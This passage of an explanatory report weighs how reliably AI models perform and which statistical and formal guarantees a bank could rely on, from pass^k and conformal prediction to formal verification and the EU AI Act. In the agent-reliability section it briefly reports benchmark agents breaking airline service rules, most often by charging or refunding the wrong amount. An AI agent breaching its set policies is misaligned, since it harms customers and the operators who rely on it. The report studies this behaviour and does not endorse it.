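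Larger models did better within each family. The rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The effect of reasoning depended on the model. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. More reasoning also produced longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong.

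These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers looked for difficult questions and required detailed sources. A claim can also be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. The judge was itself a language model, and its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human reviewers 87.9% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

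Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers suspect that a few mentions of a real item in the training text are enough to lead a model to guess. Asking about a little-known regulation may therefore be riskier for a bank than asking about one that doesn't exist.

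Larger models aren't necessarily better at recognising invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports how 57 models responded to 200 made-up microbe names when the instructions allowed them to answer "NA". The rate of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, although it had the highest hallucination rate of all the models in Fan and colleagues' test. The larger GPT-5 gave false answers for 2.5% of the names. A small model can therefore be good at rejecting invented names but poor at supplying accurate details about real ones.

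Newer models still make false statements. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial grid worlds, in which the right answer is always known. In the 12 hardest settings, GPT-5.5 had an average hallucination rate of 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 17.8%, while OpenAI's much older o3 had 15.5%. The researchers picked these settings because at least five models did badly on them, so the rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions, and both newer models already have successors. But a bank can't assume that replacing an old model with a new one will reduce every kind of false statement.

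## How consistently current systems succeed

A model that misreads the same kind of payslip every time is much easier for a bank to plan around than one that reads a payslip correctly in the morning and misreads it in the afternoon. Both can have the same accuracy in a single run, so researchers run each task several times and count the successes in two ways. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in k tries, and *pass^k* is the share it completes in all k.

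Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 80% on 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks and never completes the other 20, so its pass@5 (the share of tasks completed at least once in five tries) and its pass^5 (the share completed in all five) are both 80%. The second has an independent 80% chance of completing each task on every try, so its expected pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and its expected pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 33%.

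Pass@k suits someone who can check the answers. A bank usually acts on the first answer it gets, so pass^k tells it more.

Real results fall between these two extremes. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested language models on 119 positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with three tries at each. In one version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 22.1% of individual tries. It succeeded at least once on 38.7% of the positions and all three times on 5.9%. If every try had had the same independent chance of success, those last two figures would have been 52.7% and 1.1%, so some positions must have been consistently harder for it than others. However, 5.9% is only seven positions, and when the researchers drew random sets of ten, about half the sets included none that the model had solved all three times.

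### Many steps in a row

The arithmetic of pass^k also applies to an agent that has to get many steps right to finish one task. If each step has an independent 98% chance of success, the agent completes 50 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.98^50). To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right, or make roughly a tenth as many mistakes.

An agent that can find and repair its own mistakes does better than this. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and it finishes about 90% of the tasks. If it repairs only half, it finishes about 61%. More inference compute can support this checking, but some steps can't be undone. If five of the 50 steps are payments that the agent can't reverse, each of those steps still has a 98% chance of success. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its other mistakes would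 then finish only about 83% of the tasks.

Mistakes may also be concentrated in certain tasks. If half the tasks are so easy that the agent makes no mistakes, and it makes mistakes in 4% of steps on the rest, the average error rate is still 2%, but the agent finishes 56% of all tasks instead of 36%. A per-step error rate is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent will finish.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, attributed the growing length of the tasks that models could complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

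### Two years of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

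Each model attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how it picks tokens. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each agent how confident it was when it finished. Their twelve measures cover four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What it covers | Newer models |
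|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost when the agent repeats a task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording, format changes and tool failures | Most models cope well with failures and format changes; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results and separates successes from failures | Better calibration; mixed results on separating successes from failures |
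| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Far fewer broken rules |

The researchers scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An airline agent that approves a refund in three runs and refuses the same refund in two therefore scores close to zero.

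The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed while the overall score rose only a little. The overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

Calibration clearly improved, but on GAIA newer models were no better than older ones at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some were worse. Without that difference, a clerk who has time to check one answer in five can't tell which ones to check. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would especially matter to a bank.

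Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to attempt a task. The scoring may also contribute, because a model that fails a task all five times gets the same consistency score of 1 as a model that succeeds all five times.

The study's 15 models and two benchmarks are too few to support the conclusion in Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem. A newer experiment points the other way. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each to find the cause of a fault, and Sol's main advantage on this task was its consistency. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol. But the share solved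 in some runs and not in others was 7% or 8% for Sol, compared with 32% to 36% for Luna, so Sol solved at least 26 points more of the cases in all three runs.

The same experiment shows that a single run can establish little. With the coding agent Codex, Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three runs. Another method that used the same model scored between 66% and 71%, so someone who ran each method once could have ranked either one first.

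Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another might give different results. A language model judged which rules the agents had broken. Switching off randomness probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

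### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep writing harder ones. Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can find and exclude, the other on a new set each day. One argument against measuring reliability separately is that it will come with greater capability, because a model that is always right is also consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" otherwise.

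The objection is somewhat stronger than this reply allows. If a model's average accuracy is a, the share of tasks that it fails at least once in k runs can't exceed k(1 − a), so

pass^k ≥ 1 − k(1 − a).

An agent with 99.9% accuracy has a pass^5 (the rate at which it succeeds in all five attempts at a task) of at least 99.5%, so accuracy can ensure consistency without being perfect. At 80% accuracy, however, pass^5 could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Many agents are in that range, so their consistency is worth measuring separately.

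The formula also applies only to repeated runs under the same conditions. A model that is 99.9% accurate with one wording of its instructions might be far less accurate with another.

### Elementary questions

Questions that almost anyone can answer are good for testing consistency, because accuracy on them is already high. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such questions that Google DeepMind researchers built. The test has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

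The researchers tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. To get credit for a group of four related prompts, a model had to answer all four correctly on repeated runs. By that standard, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, even though each of them solved every group at least once. Across all 18 models, the share of groups a model solved at least once exceeded the share it solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

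Part of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row (four prompts with four runs each) 61% of the time. A score of 85.8% is therefore compatible with a small error rate per answer. The stricter figure may still be the relevant one for a bank that asks the same few things about every applicant.

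About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Longer reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This fits the earlier experiments with altered photographs, in which reasoning helped little once a model had misread the image.

These results overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that models find hard. Each group started from a seed prompt that at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got wrong at least once in four tries. Some questions also pass this filter by chance. If every model had a 99% chance of answering correctly on each try, at least one of the 20 tries would still fail about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18).

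Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" by frontier models over the previous six months. Some of that progress may come from the filter, which selected for mistakes made by models available in May and June 2026 and so put those models at a disadvantage against later ones. *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), from the Italian site LSDI, notes that the test is not an independent evaluation, since Google DeepMind sells some of the models in it.

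### The length of task a model can be trusted with

METR measures how a model's success rate changes with the length of a task. It times skilled people on a large set of software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people took. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted rate is 80%.

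GPT-5 can complete much longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post (tdo, 2025), relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a more than fivefold difference.

METR gives no figure for higher success rates. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A rough extrapolation from GPT-5's two published horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, assuming the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles.

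That extension relies on the shape of the curve, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found to be wrong in places. In its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore move a system's time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, while moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

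METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5's 50% horizon, about ten months after the 50% horizon did. Higher reliability would then take longer to reach, but there would be no fixed limit on it.

Tasks at a model's 50% horizon also differ in how often the model succeeds at them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks were in each group could use the model well beyond its 80% horizon.

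More recent time horizons are much longer but much less certain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 12 hours long, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show where it would fail. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

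METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

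Critics doubt that METR's time horizons apply to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks can all be scored automatically and that few of them penalize a single mistake, so recovering from errors is easier than it would be for an agent that sends payments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own internal work. In those records, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. The records are weak evidence about a trend because they cover one company over four months, but they come from real work.

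### What a clean test record can establish

A bank could set the benchmarks aside and test a model on its own cases until it was satisfied. How satisfied it may be depends on the number of trials. In the earlier payslip example, 1,000 cases without a mistake put the error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The same calculation for n independent trials without a failure puts the failure rate, at that confidence, below about

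3/n.

The 3 appears because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5% for any large n. One failure in the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

A few trials often miss occasional failures. A model that mishandles a prompt 5% of the time will pass three trials in a row 86% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that many prompts that appeared safe after three or fewer trials occasionally produced failures with more repetition. The extra trials also changed which models ranked as safest.

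Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, an airline would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. That would take one aircraft flying without a break about 342,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 about 34 years.

Computing power lets a bank test software faster by running many copies at once. At 1,000 decisions a second, three billion test decisions take 35 days. But to score the test, someone has to know the right answer in all three billion cases. For loans, the answer is whether the customer repaid, and no bank has that many customers. The bank could generate artificial applicants with known outcomes, but it would then be testing the model against the bank's own assumptions about who repays.

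Running a model five times on each of 200 applicant files shows how consistent it is on those files. The 1,000 runs are not 1,000 independent trials, because any kind of applicant missing from the 200 files is missing from every run.

A test gives weaker evidence about a small group than about everyone tested. Suppose the bank tests 3,000 applications without a mistake, and 30 of them come from people who have just returned from abroad. The failure rate over all applicants is probably below 0.1%, but for the returning applicants the test shows only that the rate is probably below about 10%.

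Like the payslip limit, all these limits depend on future cases resembling the tests. The bank also has to start counting again when its supplier updates the model, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

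## Which guarantees are available, and under what assumptions

A clean test record gives the bank an upper limit on how often a model fails overall, but it doesn't help a clerk decide which outputs to doubt. Other methods attach a guarantee to each output, or rule out certain failures. All depend on assumptions, and extra computing power helps each in a different way.

### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

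*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, which needs only a trained model and some fresh cases with known outcomes.

Suppose the bank sets aside 999 past loans that the model never saw in training. For each loan it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A repaid loan to which the model gave a 90% chance of repayment scores 0.1. The bank sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

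(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where n is the number of loans set aside and α is the error rate the bank will accept. For an error rate of 10%, this is 1,000 × 0.9, so the bank takes the 900th smallest score. Say it is 0.70. For each new applicant, the set then contains every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. The woman with a 0.90 chance of repaying gets the set "repaid". An applicant with a 0.60 chance gets both outcomes, because the 0.40 for "defaulted" also passes.

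The guarantee follows from counting. If the new applicant comes from the same distribution as the 999 others, the score for her true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted list. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the set contains the true outcome. The argument requires only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. It holds regardless of how good the model is.

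A bad model still produces valid sets, but they aren't much use. A program could ignore the application and still be right 90% of the time by naming both outcomes nine times in ten and neither the rest of the time. Computing power helps make the sets more informative. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* notes that small models tend to produce uninformative sets, and proposes sending only the difficult cases to a larger one. A larger model might narrow a photograph down to two possible labels where a small one leaves fifty, with the same coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer).

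The guarantee also holds only on average over all applicants, so if seasonal workers are 5% of applicants, the sets could be wrong for all of them and right for 94.7% of everyone else. The bank can calibrate each group separately, but it needs enough past cases from each one. With fewer than nine, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the set has to contain every outcome. Angelopoulos and Bates add that, in general, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input.

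Even with 90% coverage, more than one in ten definite answers can be wrong. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants get a set containing both outcomes, which can't be wrong. All 100 permitted errors may then fall on the other 500, so a fifth of the definite answers would be wrong. Coverage also varies with which cases are in the calibration set. With about 1,000 calibration cases, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

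### Adjusting to a changing population

Exchangeability fails when the distribution shifts. If the only change is in the mix of applicants, as when the city bank opened branches in farming country, the bank can give farmers more weight in the calibration set. But *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) states that this works only if farmers with a given record still repay as often as before, and if the bank knows the change in the mix or can estimate it very accurately.

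Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that needs neither condition. It changes the working error rate α_t after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10%.

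They proved that, whatever happens to the data, the actual error rate over T cases differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting value. If that is 0.1, the limit is about 181/T. It is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and under two after 10,000. The proof works because a long run of misses eventually pushes the working rate below zero, and the method then includes every possible answer, which can't be wrong. In a sufficiently chaotic market, the method might keep its promise largely by giving forecasts that exclude nothing.

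In tests on 12 stocks, the adaptive method predicted ranges for market volatility with close to 90% coverage. The ordinary method clearly failed on several, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Later versions react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and adapts to the size of the shift. In a simulation with a sudden change, the method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) covered 90.5% of outcomes with intervals averaging 2.9 units wide. Four competing methods used intervals 3.9 to 6.3 units wide and covered more outcomes than required on average, but performed poorly just after the change.

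All these methods need the outcome of one case before they can adjust for later ones. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but loan outcomes can take years, however much computing power the bank has.

### How often a model must decline

A bank that wants few errors among the answers it acts on can let the model abstain on difficult cases and pass them to an officer. Simply accepting answers above some confidence level doesn't generally guarantee a limit on their error rate, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out. The bank has to choose the level using cases with known answers and allow for chance in that sample.

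Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, worked out the least a model must abstain. If its error rate on all cases is μ and the target for accepted answers is α, the model must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 payslips wrong and the bank will accept a 10% error rate. Even if the model's confidence picked out its mistakes perfectly, it would have to decline 156 payslips. That leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, which is just under 10%. Real confidence scores also reject some correct answers, so the actual number will be higher.

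More compute can lower this minimum by producing a better model. In Kotte's tests on finding names in news text, the minimum was 35.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 15.6% for one with 72 billion. But at strict error targets, the best of three statistical methods still certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. Kotte also calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another. In 16 cases, the model's overall error rate on the second dataset exceeded the target, and in 14 of these the error rate among accepted answers did too. An alternative method that received full feedback certified none of the 16, which was safe but left the user with no answers to accept. Kotte's paper is a single-author preprint, and the models it tests are small by current standards.

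Lenders also see outcomes only for the applicants they accept. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes an algorithm that controls the error rate among accepted answers with similarly partial feedback. The margin in its guarantee shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the margin takes about four times as many cases.

### Certifying that small changes don't matter

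Conformal prediction assumes that new applicants resemble past ones, and a forger who adjusts her payslip pixel by pixel violates that assumption. *Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee against small deliberate changes. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this answer can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the winning answer to a noisy copy with probability p, then no change smaller than

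σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 1 for 84%, 2 for 97.7% and 3 for 99.87%. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image.

This holds because the noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. Altering the image moves the cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the probability of the winning answer can fall. It falls most when the boundary between the model's answers is flat and at right angles to the direction of the change. In that case, a change of size r lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which equals one half when r is σΦ⁻¹(p).

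The software can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample. If all n noisy copies give the same answer, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. With σ at 0.5, 1,000 copies then certify a radius of 1.23, and 100,000 copies certify 1.91. Even when every copy agrees, a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by only about 55%.

The extra copies could still matter to the bank. The earlier forger changed each of 150,528 numbers by 1/255, a total change of √150,528/255, or 1.52. With 1,000 copies, the bank could not rule out that she had changed the answer, but with 100,000 it could.

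Cohen and colleagues trained smoothed models on ImageNet and counted how many test images each model classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct, certified or not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. The percentages are from 2019, when certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Chips have since become much faster, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still described the time required as the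 method's main weakness.

A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so smoothing can also certify a mistake, such as taking a forged payslip for a genuine one. The guarantee also covers only small numerical changes. Redrawing one digit of a salary might turn 100 white pixels black, a change of about 17, which is far outside any of these radii.

### Proving properties of a network

Smoothing relies on random samples, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. *Formal verification* avoids this in principle, because it treats the network as a mathematical formula and either proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range or finds an input that violates it.

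Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes 2a − b and another computes a − 2b. Each replaces a negative result with zero, as units in many networks do. The network outputs the first unit's result minus the second's, and the bank wants to prove that this output always exceeds 0.3.

A quick method tracks the possible range of each unit. The first lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the second between 0 and 0.4, so this method shows only that the output is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. That isn't enough to prove the property. The verifier can then consider two cases. If a − 2b is positive, the output simplifies to a + b. Otherwise, it is 2a − b. Both are at least 0.5, which proves the property.

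Each undecided unit, meaning one that could be either positive or zero, doubles the number of cases. With 50 such units there can be over a thousand trillion. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by proving many at once, but nobody knows a method that is fast on all networks, because the problem is *NP-complete*. A violating input is easy to check once found, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle in a very large class of logic puzzles, because a network's units can encode the puzzle's rules. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed for the worst of these problems grows exponentially with their size. In those cases, doubling the computing power might let a verifier handle only one more undecided unit.

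Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that even the networks they did work on needed special training that limited what they could learn. The field now has an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools. That year's problems included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, though the tools could not necessarily settle every question about it. Leading language models are far larger. One tool in the 2025 competition used conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but could then give only probabilistic guarantees.

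Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong result, so a tool gains on average from answering only when its answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

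Rounding causes another difficulty. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the network runs with limited precision, so an output very close to the boundary can fall on either side. Until 2026 the competition allowed a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another earned credit for a counterexample to it. The new rules remove that contradiction, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem remains.

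Proving properties of a credit model with 30 fields is more promising than proving them of a language model. The bank might want to prove that a higher income, with everything else equal, never lowers an applicant's chance of a loan. That property compares two runs of the same model, which the standard language for stating such problems couldn't express until a new version came out in 2026. But someone still has to think of the property. A proof about income gives no assurance about the rural customers with false defaults, and no one can write a formula for "will repay" to verify the model against.

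### When a program checks the proof

Computing power can do much more to provide a guarantee in mathematics, where some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. The check is equally reliable whether the factors came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

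Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to whole theorems. The author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the permitted rules. This strict checking makes it worthwhile for a language model to try repeatedly, because the kernel rejects failed attempts and even thousands of them do no harm. Users have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the rules, but not the model.

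In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many of them with proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians therefore have to check those results line by line. For results with Lean proofs, they mainly have to check whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the manuscript claims.

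Machine-checked proof is the strongest exception to the sceptical claim. More computing power makes a model more likely to find a proof, and the kernel then makes the result dependable by checking it. Neither is enough alone, because an unchecked proof may be wrong and the kernel needs a proof to check.

The remaining weakness is in translating an intention into a formal statement. Suppose the bank wants software that never approves a loan whose payments exceed a third of the customer's income. A programmer writes this as "payment ≤ income / 3", and a model finds a proof that the software obeys it. But if the payment field is monthly and the income field is yearly, the software may approve monthly payments of up to four times the customer's monthly income, even though the proof is valid.

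### Extending proofs to the world

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees to AI systems that act outside mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally, as long as its outputs come with such a proof or bound.

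The bank's world model might include the assumption that at most 8% of accepted applicants default. At the earlier figures of €1,000 profit per repaid loan and €9,000 loss per default, a verifier could then prove that a thousand loans have an expected profit of at least €200,000. If a recession pushed defaults to 12%, the proof would still be correct, but its premise would be false and the expected result would be a loss of €200,000.

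A guarantee doesn't strictly require an exact model of the world. Critics object that no such model exists, and that people, economies and diseases are much harder to describe than a circuit, but a model can give ranges instead of exact values. Engineers likewise rarely know the precise load on a bridge, so they design for one well above anything they expect. A monitor can stop the system when observations fall outside the model's ranges. This works best where physics sets the limits and stopping is safe, as it may be for a drone that can land. It works less well for the bank, which can't take back a loan if next year's economy turns out to be unusual.

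Wider ranges also make the guarantee less useful. If the bank allows for a default rate of up to 15%, the verifier will probably reject nearly every lending policy. Computing power can help search for policies and proofs, or test a world model against past records, but only experience of the world can justify the ranges.

### A person in the loop

Many organisations rely on human review instead, usually without measuring how well it works. Suppose the bank's model gets 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of these errors but also overturns 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions. That leaves 80 old errors and adds 192 new ones, so the total falls from 400 to 272. If the reviewer grows tired and catches only 40% of the errors, 240 old errors remain and the total is 432, more than the 400 without review.

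Real reviewers have shown such limits. As described earlier, doctors corrected little of the health algorithm's bias in their review, and the experts who re-examined ImageNet labels often disagreed at first.

Review works best when the reviewer has information that the model lacked. A loan officer who phones an employer can expose a forged payslip, but rereading the form adds little. Faster models can make review less effective, because a bank that processes more applications with the same staff has less time to check each one. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 files takes more than 800 hours.

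The bank can at least measure its reviewers' miss rate by mixing in files with known errors. If they catch all 100 planted errors, their miss rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. This assumes that the real errors are no harder to spot than the planted ones and that the reviewers stay equally alert.

### What the law asks for

European law doesn't require a strict guarantee. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and take measures against problems such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical error rate or minimum amount of computing power.

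The word "appropriate" lets the standard differ between a loan and a medical diagnosis, but it leaves a bank unsure whether a 4% error rate would satisfy a regulator. A conformal guarantee or a formal proof could serve as evidence, although the article requires neither.

The EU has also postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).
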